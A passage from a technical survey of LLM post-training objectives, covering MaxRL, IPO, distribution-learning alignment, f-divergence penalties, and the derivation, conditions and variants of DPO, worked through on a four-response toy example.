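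In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) use this identity to connect conditioning with MaxRL, which maximises the logarithm of the success rate $\rho_\theta$. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had derived MaxRL from supervised learning. They treat the correct answer as an observed label and the model's reasoning as a hidden variable, which makes $\log\rho_\theta$ the log-likelihood of the label.

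Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same reward maximises $\rho_\theta$ rather than $\log\rho_\theta$. Since $\nabla\log\rho_\theta=\nabla\rho_\theta/\rho_\theta$, the logarithm gives more weight to prompts that the model rarely solves. Both methods sample $N$ responses and add up the gradients of $\log\pi_\theta$ for the $K$ correct ones, so the only change to the code is to divide the sum by $K$ instead of $N$. If there are no correct responses, the gradient is zero. Tajwar and colleagues prove that with finite $N$ this gives prompts a weight of $(1-(1-\rho)^N)/\rho$, which approaches $1/\rho$ as $N$ grows. More samples therefore bring the objective closer to $\log\rho_\theta$ as well as reducing noise.

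The next table shows the weights that different objectives give to $\nabla\rho$. GRPO is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for a prompt.

| Objective | Solved 1% of the time | Solved 30% | Solved 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 2.2 | 10.1 |
| MaxRL, 16 samples | 14.9 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Exact log success rate | 100 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

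GRPO increases the weight of prompts that are nearly always solved as much as that of prompts that are nearly always failed.

Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per prompt. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. It also improved pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, over both the starting model and GRPO in 7 of 8 combinations of model and benchmark. Given a perfect verifier, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO. In a longer run on a fixed set of school problems, GRPO's single-attempt accuracy peaked after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook it only after about 30.

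MaxRL's better pass@k more likely comes from its weighting across prompts, which devotes less of the training to problems that the model already solves. Its target $\pi_\theta^+$ does not protect variety on each prompt, because MaxRL has no reference model and the target moves with the policy. On a single prompt, its gradient has the same direction as the gradient in ordinary reinforcement learning. If the toy policy's four log-probabilities are treated as free parameters, one gradient step of size 1 on $\log\rho_\theta$ from the starting point changes C's odds against D from 2:1 to about 2.5:1, because samples of C are twice as common.

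### Win rates

A reward is one summary of how a response fares in comparisons. Another is its win rate, the chance that people prefer it to a response drawn from some sampling policy $\mu$. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, cover both with one objective, which they call ΨPO:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

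Here $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function and $\tau$ has the role of $\beta$. The derivation of the exponential tilt applies unchanged, with the average of $\Psi$ as the reward. If $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ and preferences follow Bradley–Terry, that average is $r(y)$ minus a constant, so the target is the usual tilt. If $\Psi$ is the identity, the average is the win rate $w(y)$ and the target is

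$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\big(w(y)/\tau\big)$$

This second case, identity preference optimisation (IPO), makes no Bradley–Terry assumption. Win rates exist even when preferences are cyclic. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 70 to 30, and $\mu$ gives the three equal probability, every win rate is 0.5 and the target is the reference model.

In the toy example, responses A to D have win rates of 0.309, 0.508, 0.699 and 0.841 against the reference model, counting ties as half a win. At $\tau=1$ the target barely differs from the reference model, and D's probability rises only from 0.1 to 0.138. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, no response's odds against another can rise by more than a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$. Reproducing the tilt's 5:1 odds of D against A takes $\tau=0.177$. At that value, the win-rate target gives C 0.350 and D 0.392, while the tilt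 gives them 0.314 and 0.427. The win-rate target favours D over C less because win rates bunch together near the top, where nearly every opponent is weaker.

The win-rate target therefore depends on the opponent. Against an opponent that always answers D, the gap in win rate between C and D grows from 0.143 to 0.231, and the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.199 to 0.072. With the log-odds version under Bradley–Terry, changing the opponent does not change the target.

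Azar and colleagues prefer the bounded version because, with the unbounded one, the KL penalty weakens as labels approach certainty. If everyone prefers $y$ to $y'$, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when the reward gap is infinite. The tilt then gives $y'$ a probability of zero whatever the value of $\tau$, so the KL penalty has no effect. Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but small samples often are. When 80% of people prefer $y$, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time, and with a single label per pair, every observed preference is unanimous.

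The problem is worse for direct preference optimisation (DPO). A separately trained reward model usually underfits, because developers regularise it and stop its training early. Its reward gaps therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO skips this step and fits the policy directly to the preferences. The argument strictly applies only to a model that can set each response's probability freely. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, and conflicting labels on similar responses limit how large a gap it can fit.

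IPO fits its target with a squared loss on pairs. Define the policy's log-ratio gap as

$$h_\theta(y^+,y^-)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}$$

The loss is the average of $\big(h_\theta(y^+,y^-)-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$. The target for the gap $h_\theta$ is the same finite value, $\tfrac{1}{2\tau}$, for every observed win, so the loss penalises a gap that is too large as much as one that is too small by the same amount.

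When both responses in each pair are independent draws from $\mu$, least squares with a constant goal gives a gap exactly equal to the difference in win rates divided by $\tau$. This can differ from the average label for a pair. At $\tau=1$, D beats A 95.3% of the time, so the label averages $0.5\times(0.953-0.047)=0.453$, but the win-rate target requires a gap of 0.532. The two differ because least squares fits all the pairs at once, and the gaps must be consistent with each other: D's gap over A is its gap over B plus B's gap over A. On a dataset that compared only D with A, the fitted gap would stay at 0.453. The uniqueness proof also requires that $\mu$ and the reference model can produce the same responses, since the loss does not constrain the probability of a response that never appears.

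The experiments in the paper are small, and none involved a language model. In one, Azar and colleagues trained policies with the DPO and IPO losses on three actions, using one comparison per pair, all consistent with a single ranking. DPO converged to always choosing the top action at every $\tau$ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when $\tau$ was large. These results confirm the algebra.

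### Preferences defined by the target itself

In every case so far, judgements supply a score and the developer supplies a reference model. Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, a paper first posted in 2025 that they later retitled *Beyond RLHF* (2025), assume instead that an ideal language model $\pi^*$ exists and that its own probabilities determine what people prefer:

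$$P(a\succ b\mid x)=\sigma\big(\gamma\log\pi^*(a\mid x)-\gamma\log\pi^*(b\mid x)\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with reward $\gamma\log\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\exp(r/\gamma)$ and doesn't depend on the reference model. The exponential tilt would give the same target if the reference model were uniform. In the toy example at $\gamma=1$, D has probability 0.644 and A has 0.032.

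Yun and colleagues motivate their approach with three objections to RLHF. Most theory proves that an algorithm converges to the solution of the RLHF objective, which they consider circular because it presupposes that this solution is the right one. They add that the data contain preferences but no rewards, so "maximise reward" has no formal meaning until the reward is defined. Finally, they argue that a regulariser should fade as data accumulate, but shrinking the penalty weight $\beta$ to zero makes the RLHF solution deterministic, while keeping it fixed ties the policy to the reference model however much data there is.

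The charge of circularity is fair, but the dilemma is less convincing. It depends on viewing the KL penalty as a guard against overfitting. On the Bayesian reading, the reference model is part of the definition of the target, and more comparisons only make the estimate of $r$ more accurate. A deterministic solution is also no problem for someone who wants the single best answer.

The paper's own assumption also has a drawback. Log-probabilities of whole texts vary with length and wording as well as quality. A long answer can easily be 50 nats less probable than a short one that is no better, and under the formula with $\gamma=1$, people would choose the short one practically every time. Setting $\gamma=0.01$ reduces the gap to 0.5, so they would choose it 62% of the time. But a small $\gamma$ also means that preferences carry little information about $\pi^*$, and the error bounds grow as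 $1/\gamma^2$.

The assumption leads to three training objectives. The first, preference maximum likelihood (PMLE), minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid x)}\right)$$

plus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-ratio inside the sigmoid and has no separate penalty. The second, preference distillation, starts by training a reward model. The policy then learns to reproduce the reward model's predicted probabilities, such as 95.3% for D over A, in place of the annotators' all-or-nothing labels. The third minimises the reverse KL to the model that the learned reward $\hat r$ implies, which amounts to maximising

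$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\hat r]+\gamma H(\pi_\theta)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the policy. This is the RLHF objective with an added entropy bonus, the "minor correction" that the paper proposes. Its solution is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta+\gamma}\right)$$

The exponent on the reference probability is below 1, so it flattens the reference model and shifts probability towards rare responses. With $\beta=\gamma=0.5$ and the true toy rewards, responses A to D have probabilities 0.054, 0.126, 0.281 and 0.539. The exponential tilt at $\beta=1$ applies the same $\exp(r)$ to the unflattened reference model and gives D a probability of 0.427.

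All three objectives come with a bound on the forward KL from $\pi^*$ that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. For PMLE the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{C_\Pi}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$\Pi$ is the set of models that training can reach. The theorem assumes that it is finite and contains $\pi^*$, that preferences follow the formula above exactly, and that log-probabilities stay within a range $R$ of their average. The coverage coefficient $C_\Pi$ bounds the ratio of the squared error on the target's responses to the squared error on the responses that annotators compared. The proofs also set $\beta$ to zero. The symbol $\lesssim$ omits a constant that grows exponentially in $R$. One step of the proof involves a factor of $e^{4\gamma R}$, which is about $10^{17}$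 for $\gamma=0.5$ and $R=20$ nats. The theorem therefore establishes a rate of convergence, but developers can't use it to estimate how many comparisons they need.

For the reverse-KL objective, the coverage coefficient concerns only the reward model, which Yun and colleagues expect to come from a smaller class that is easier to learn. They present the resulting tighter bound as the first theoretical explanation of why RLHF tends to outperform DPO. The explanation is plausible, but comparing two upper bounds does not show which actual error is smaller. The bound also assumes that reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum.

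They tested the objectives on summarising Reddit posts, with Pythia models of two sizes. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. Each new objective appears below its closest existing counterpart. (REBEL fits differences in the policy's log-ratios to differences in reward by squared error.)

| Method | Win rate, 2.8B (%) | Win rate, 6.9B (%) | KL from reference, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
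| DPO | 47.3 | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| PMLE | 49.1 | 59.0 | 24.2 |
| REBEL | 71.0 | 82.5 | 29.8 |
| Preference distillation | 73.8 | 83.9 | 29.1 |
| RLHF | 72.0 | 82.0 | 24.4 |
| Reverse KL | 73.0 | 84.0 | 24.1 |

The new objective has the higher win rate in all six comparisons, by 1.0 to 3.4 points. With 600 test posts, a single win rate has a sampling error of roughly 2 points, so most of these margins are weak evidence on their own. The gap between methods with and without a reward model is above 20 points at both sizes, much larger than any effect of the target.

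For general chat, Yun and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the UltraFeedback dataset. On AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for answer length, PMLE won 53.2% of comparisons and DPO 44.7%, while preference distillation won 54.5% and REBEL 52.0%. On Arena Hard the new objectives led by 1.4 and 2.1 points, and on MT-Bench the pairs were level. PMLE's 8.5-point lead over DPO is the largest effect in the paper, but PMLE differs from DPO in both its target and its explicit KL penalty, which is computed on the policy's own samples. That penalty alone could explain the gain, without the preference assumption. Yun and colleagues did not test the entropy-corrected objective on chat, so the only evidence for that correction in language models is the gains of 1.0 and 2.0 points on summarisation.

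### Other divergences in the penalty

A developer can also keep the reward and replace the penalty. An $f$-divergence measures distance by applying a convex function $f$, with $f(1)=0$, to the ratio of two distributions:

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

The usual penalty corresponds to $f(t)=t\log t$. The Lagrange-multiplier argument carries over, and wherever the solution is positive it satisfies

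$$f'\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)=\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}$$

with $\lambda$ set so that the probabilities add to one. Choosing $f(t)=-\log t$ makes the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which averages over the reference model. The condition then gives the formula that Huang and colleagues prove, $\pi^*=\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/(\lambda-r)$, where $\lambda$ must exceed the highest reward. In the toy example $\lambda$ is 3.177.

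Both penalties belong to a family of divergences with one parameter, $\alpha$. Kruszewski and colleagues use this family to fit a target, but it can also be used as a penalty. The constant $\lambda$ differs between rows, and $\beta=1$ throughout.

| Penalty | Factor applied to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0$, forward KL | $1/(\lambda-r)$ | 0.126 | 0.138 | 0.170 | 0.566 |
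| $\alpha=1/2$, Hellinger | $4/(\lambda-r)^2$ | 0.106 | 0.145 | 0.227 | 0.521 |
| $\alpha=1$, the usual KL | $\exp(r-\lambda)$ | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 |
| $\alpha=2$, chi-squared | $\max(0,\,r-\lambda)$ | 0 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.300 |

The forward KL penalty becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response that the reference model produces, but it only slightly penalises making a rare response much more common. It therefore leaves more probability on both A and D than the usual penalty does. The chi-squared penalty leaves less on both, because it grows with the square of the ratio, which limits the probability of D, and because the policy can drop A altogether. With a large $\beta$ the four targets nearly coincide, because the penalty functions have the same curvature at a ratio of 1.

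All of these penalties multiply the probabilities of responses with equal rewards by the same factor. If the reward is 1 or 0, the correct answers therefore keep their relative probabilities. Huang and colleagues apply this to reinforcement learning by measuring the penalty relative to the current policy. An ideal update raises the success rate and leaves $\pi_\theta^+$ unchanged, so the probabilities of C and D would stay at a ratio of two to one after any number of updates. They argue that real updates drift because each one relies on a finite sample, and that the accumulated noise steadily reduces variety among the correct answers.

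They propose penalising only that drift, using the conditional penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta^+\|\pi_{\text{ref}}^+)$. For a move from the toy reference model to the success-conditioned target, the ordinary penalty is 1.20 nats and the conditional penalty is zero. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the MATH dataset with GRPO under each penalty. At penalty strengths that preserved the variety of correct answers about equally well, the conditional penalty gave consistently higher accuracy over 20 passes through the data.

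## Fitting the target by classifying pairs

RLHF trains a reward model on comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to fit the policy to the exponential tilt $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both stages with a single classification loss on the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither samples from the policy during training nor the partition function $Z$.

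### From the target to a loss in four steps

Taking the logarithm of the closed form and solving for the reward, with the prompt $x$ left out for brevity, gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log Z+\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

In the toy example, the log-ratios of target to reference for A to D are −1.548, −0.548, 0.452 and 1.452. Adding $\log Z=1.548$ to each returns the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. For real text nobody knows $Z$, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so subtracting one reward from another removes it:

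$$r(y)-r(y')=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference. Inserting it expresses the annotators' choices in terms of the target:

$$P(y\succ y')=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\right)$$

The target is still unknown. The last step puts the policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and fits $\theta$ to the observed labels by maximum likelihood:

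$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb E_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity $\hat r_\theta=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the policy's implicit reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, it is the reward for which the current policy would be optimal. DPO is therefore ordinary reward-model training with $\hat r_\theta$ as the reward model.

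Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model, and each is the sum of the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. The reference model's values never change, so Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, suggests computing them once before training, which halves peak memory use.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward in this form doesn't restrict which rewards the policy can express, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. Rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt are interchangeable here, and exactly one reward in each such group has the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is the one whose partition function equals 1. In the toy example, that reward is the list of log-ratios above.

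The derivation also works for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett–Luce model generalises Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices. At each step, the annotator picks one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to $\exp(r)$. The probability of each choice is a ratio, so $Z$ cancels again. Under the toy rewards, an annotator ranks the four responses in the order D, C, B, A with probability 0.644 × 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.313.

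### The gradient and the weight on each pair

Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb E\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)-\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A descent step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one. The weight is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the opposite label, so pairs that the policy misclassifies count most. (Anyone checking signs should use the gradient in the main text of the DPO paper, since its appendix swaps the two responses inside the sigmoid.)

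Annotators prefer D in the pair (D, A) 95.3% of the time. When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero.

| Policy | Predicted chance of D | Loss if D wins | Loss if A wins | Average loss | Weight if D wins | Weight if A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Target $\pi^*$ | 0.953 | 0.049 | 3.049 | 0.191 | 0.047 | 0.953 |

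At the reference model, both labels have the same weight, and because D wins far more often, the average gradient favours D. At the target, the frequent label has probability 0.953 and weight 0.047, while the rare label has probability 0.047 and weight 0.953, so their contributions to the average gradient are equal and opposite, and cancel. Each label still has a nonzero gradient at $\pi^*$, so training on one label at a time keeps moving the policy around the optimum. The average loss at $\pi^*$ is 0.191, and no classifier can do better, because annotators do not always agree.

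The weight stops the gap from growing. Without it, the average push on this pair would be 0.953 − 0.047 = 0.905 in favour of D for every policy, including one that already always answers D. Rafailov and colleagues tried an unweighted version, and the language model degenerated.

### What the loss recovers

The cancellation at $\pi^*$ assumed that preferences follow Bradley–Terry. Pukdee and colleagues describe what the loss fits in general. Let $P$ be the distribution of the records in the dataset. Under $P$, let $p$ be the probability of a record with prompt $x$, winner $y$ and loser $y'$, and let $q$ be the probability of the same record with winner and loser swapped. The true preference probability is the share of comparisons between the two responses that $y$ wins:

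$$\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)=\frac{p}{p+q}$$

The discriminative objective is the average of $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$. Grouping the records by which two responses they compare, regardless of who won, turns it into

$$\mathcal L_{\text{disc}}(r)=C+c\;\mathbb E_{(x,\{y,y'\})\sim\tilde P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\Big(\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence here is between two coin flips with the given probabilities. $\tilde P$ is the distribution of the pairs that the dataset compares, $C$ does not depend on the reward, and $c$ is the fraction of records whose two responses differ, which is normally 1. The result holds because the average loss on each pair is a cross-entropy, which is an entropy plus a KL divergence. For (D, A) at the reference model, the average loss of 0.693 is an entropy of 0.191 plus a divergence of 0.502. Replacing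 $r$ with $\hat r_\theta$ gives the same result for DPO.

Minimising the loss thus projects the true preferences onto the Bradley–Terry family, and the result depends on how often each pair is compared. Suppose people prefer B to A 73.1% of the time, and C to B equally often. Under Bradley–Terry, they would then prefer C to A 88.1% of the time, but suppose the true figure is 60%. If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the fitted probability for C over A is 71.7%. If it compares C with A only a tenth as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted probability rises to 85.2%.

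Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data by altering a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no reward could reproduce them but the projection stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted rewards were close to the expected ones for both the original and the altered preferences. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. Much of that difference would remain with any amount of data.

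The generative alternative fits a distribution $P_\phi$ to whole triplets:

$$\min_\phi\;\mathcal L_{\text{gen}}(\phi)=\mathbb E_{P}\big[-\log P_\phi(x,y^+,y^-)\big]$$

This minimises $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\phi)$, and applying the formula for $\omega$ to the fitted distribution gives its preference probabilities. With four responses to one prompt there are 12 possible pairs of winner and loser, so an unrestricted generative model has 11 free probabilities, while Bradley–Terry has only three free reward gaps. The extra freedom allows the generative model to represent cyclic preferences. But it is only a preference model, so getting a policy from it takes a further step that DPO doesn't need, because DPO's classifier is already the policy.

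With unlimited data, the generative objective recovers the true preference probabilities if its family of distributions contains $P$. The discriminative objective does so if the preferences follow Bradley–Terry and its family of rewards contains the true one. Both guarantees hold only for pairs that appear in the data.

### When the minimiser is the KL-regularised optimum

DPO's minimiser equals $\pi^*$ when preferences follow Bradley–Terry with the reward that defines $\pi^*$, the comparisons cover and connect the responses, the policy class contains $\pi^*$, and the data are unlimited. The closed form also requires a reference model with full support and a finite $Z$ (*LatentCP-DPO*, 2026). *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) assumes similar conditions in its analysis of DPO and adds that the loss must have a unique minimiser.

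Labelling errors can break the Bradley–Terry condition even when people's real preferences satisfy it. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, D beats A in 86.2% of records, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.83. Neighbouring responses such as A and B then have a gap of 0.78. The three steps from A to D add up to 2.33 rather than 1.83, so no set of rewards fits all the pairs. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that this noise biases the gradient. For each pair, the bias is the flip probability times the gradient for the wrong label minus the gradient for the right label, with the subtraction done first.

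The comparisons must connect all the responses, not just include each one. A dataset that compares only A with B and C with D fixes the odds within each pair but does not determine how probability is split between the pairs. A policy that matches the target's odds within each pair has the same DPO loss as the target, even if it gives A and B a combined 99% and the target gives them 26%. Adding comparisons of B with C, however rare, determines the split.

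The condition on the policy class is hard to satisfy in practice. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) states the equivalence for a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for each response to each prompt. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) note in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that weight decay and early stopping also restrict which policies training can reach, so the algebra behind DPO no longer strictly holds.

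With unlimited data, each pair's labels occur in their true proportions, which cannot happen in a dataset with only one label per pair.

The DPO paper's test of the shared objective did not meet this condition. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and compared average reward with KL divergence from the reference model across 22 runs. DPO got more reward at each divergence than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO could use the classifier directly. But the classifier also labelled the training pairs, and the higher-scoring response always won, whereas Bradley–Terry annotators sometimes prefer the lower-scoring one. The result is good evidence that DPO optimises well in practice, but it does not confirm the equivalence. PPO had the true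 reward and the same objective, so its lower reward reflects how well that implementation optimised.

### Why the sampling policy drops out

If all the conditions hold, the optimum does not depend on which model wrote the responses. The loss is a weighted sum of one KL divergence per pair, and the weights are the comparison frequencies. These divergences are never negative and are all zero at $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ minimises the loss for any positive weights, whether D and A make up 1% of the comparisons or 50%. Hu and colleagues state the equivalence for pairs drawn from the reference model, but for DPO it holds for any sampling policy that covers and connects the responses. IPO is different because its target is defined by win rates against the sampling policy.

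The argument fails when the divergences cannot all be zero, as in the example where people preferred C to A only 60% of the time. The weights then determine which pairs the model fits more closely.

With limited data, the choice of pairs also affects accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues bound the squared error in the fitted reward gaps by a term proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ measures how well the comparisons connect the responses. When every response has its own free reward, $\lambda$ is the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, which is zero if the graph is disconnected. For the toy responses, spreading a fixed number of comparisons over all six pairs gives a $\lambda$ 3.4 times as large as comparing only neighbours (A with B, B with C, C with D), which reduces the bound by the same factor.

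In their synthetic experiments, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. Models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, the two datasets with the lowest connectivity to the test data, correctly predicted 74.0% and 74.8% of test preferences. The model trained on SHP, which had the highest connectivity, reached 78.4%, and the one trained on UltraFeedback's own training pairs reached 82.2%. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF are largely about safety, so subject matter may explain part of the difference.

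### A disputed extra condition

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence also requires $\pi^*$ to give the preferred response a higher probability than the dispreferred one. This can fail when the reference model strongly favours the worse response and $\beta$ is large. In the toy example, the reference model makes A four times as probable as D, and for any $\beta$ above 2.16 the target still makes A more probable than D.

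But the derivation never uses that ranking. At $\beta=10$ the target gives A 0.360 and D 0.122. The log-ratio gap between D and A is 0.3, which multiplied by $\beta$ gives 3, so the predicted preference for D is 95.3%, the correct value. This policy minimises the DPO loss and maximises the KL-regularised objective. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's optimum also ranks the worse response higher in such cases. They identify a reason to doubt the shared target, which is that a strong penalty preserves the reference model's mistakes, and a falling DPO loss does not show that the policy ranks responses as people do. Their remedy changes the target by adding constraints that push the policy to rank the preferred response higher.

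### Other losses on the same margin

DPO's loss depends on the policy only through $\beta h_\theta$, where $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio gap that IPO also uses. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write a whole family of losses as

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\big[f\big(\beta h_\theta(y^+,y^-)\big)\big]$$

with $f$ a convex function that decreases at zero. The second requirement makes training start in the right direction, since $h_\theta=0$ at the reference model. Each choice of $f$ is a standard loss for binary classification. The table gives the value of $\beta h_\theta$ that minimises each loss on a single pair, for three levels of agreement among annotators.

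| Loss | $f(t)$ | 73.1% agree | 95.3% agree | All agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-t})$ | 1 | 3 | infinite |
| Hinge (SLiC) | $\max(0,1-t)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| Squared (IPO) | $(t-1)^2$ | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Exponential | $e^{-t}$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | infinite |

Tang and colleagues prove that the minimiser of any loss in the family is the KL-regularised optimum for the reward that minimises the same $f$ on the same data. That reward changes with $f$, so the theorem does not make the losses equivalent. Under Bradley–Terry, the logistic loss recovers the true reward up to a constant. The exponential loss recovers half of every reward gap, so its optimum is the exponential tilt for $2\beta$ rather than $\beta$. The squared loss recovers win rates against the sampling policy. The hinge loss gives a gap of 1 for both a bare majority and near-unanimity, so its reward does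 not reflect the strength of a preference.

$\beta$ therefore does not mean the same thing across losses. For example, the squared loss above matches the earlier IPO formula when $\beta=2\tau$. Tang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ separately for each variant, in a controlled experiment and again on summarisation. They found that the variants reached similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference model, though the best values of $\beta$ differed considerably.

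One can also replace the logarithm inside the margin. For a penalty based on another $f$-divergence, the optimum satisfies $f'(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})=(r-\lambda)/\beta$, where $f'$ is the derivative of the function that defines the divergence. Subtracting this equation for one response from the same equation for another removes $\lambda$, just as it removed $Z$. Hu and colleagues describe the resulting method, f-DPO, which keeps the logistic loss and replaces $\log$ with $f'$. With the forward KL penalty, $f'(t)=-1/t$. In the toy example, the target under that penalty gives $f'$ values of −0.177 for D and −3.177 for A, which again differ by 3. The method requires every response to have positive probability under the target, so it cannot reproduce the toy example's chi-squared target, which gives A zero probability.

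### Removing the reference model

The margin separates into a part that training changes and a part that it doesn't:

$$h_\theta(y^+,y^-)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) writes the DPO loss as a function of the policy's own log-ratio with a fixed offset for each pair. Removing the offset from the logistic loss is equivalent to using a uniform reference model, so the target becomes proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$ and the odds of D against A rise from 5:1 to 20:1. Without the offset, the predicted preference for D over A before any update is 0.2 instead of DPO's 0.5, because the policy's own log-ratio is $\log(0.1/0.4)=-1.39$. The weight on a win for D is therefore 0.8.

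On real text, the offset also cancels the differences in log-probability that come from length and wording. Without it, the loss has a large gradient on any pair whose preferred response is long, and a very small one on pairs whose preferred response was already the more probable one.

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which came out shortly before DPO, did without a reference model in its loss. *3D-Properties* (2024) gives it as

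$$\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)-\eta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

where $\delta$ is a fixed margin and $\eta$ a weight. Once the preferred response is more probable by the margin, the hinge term contributes nothing. The added term is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response, so SLiC combines a discriminative objective with a generative one, and it is the generative part that keeps good responses probable. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits later work by Liu and colleagues with dividing the probabilities by the reference model's, which regularises the loss and turns it into the hinge version of DPO in the table above.

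## Fitting from separate pools of good and bad responses

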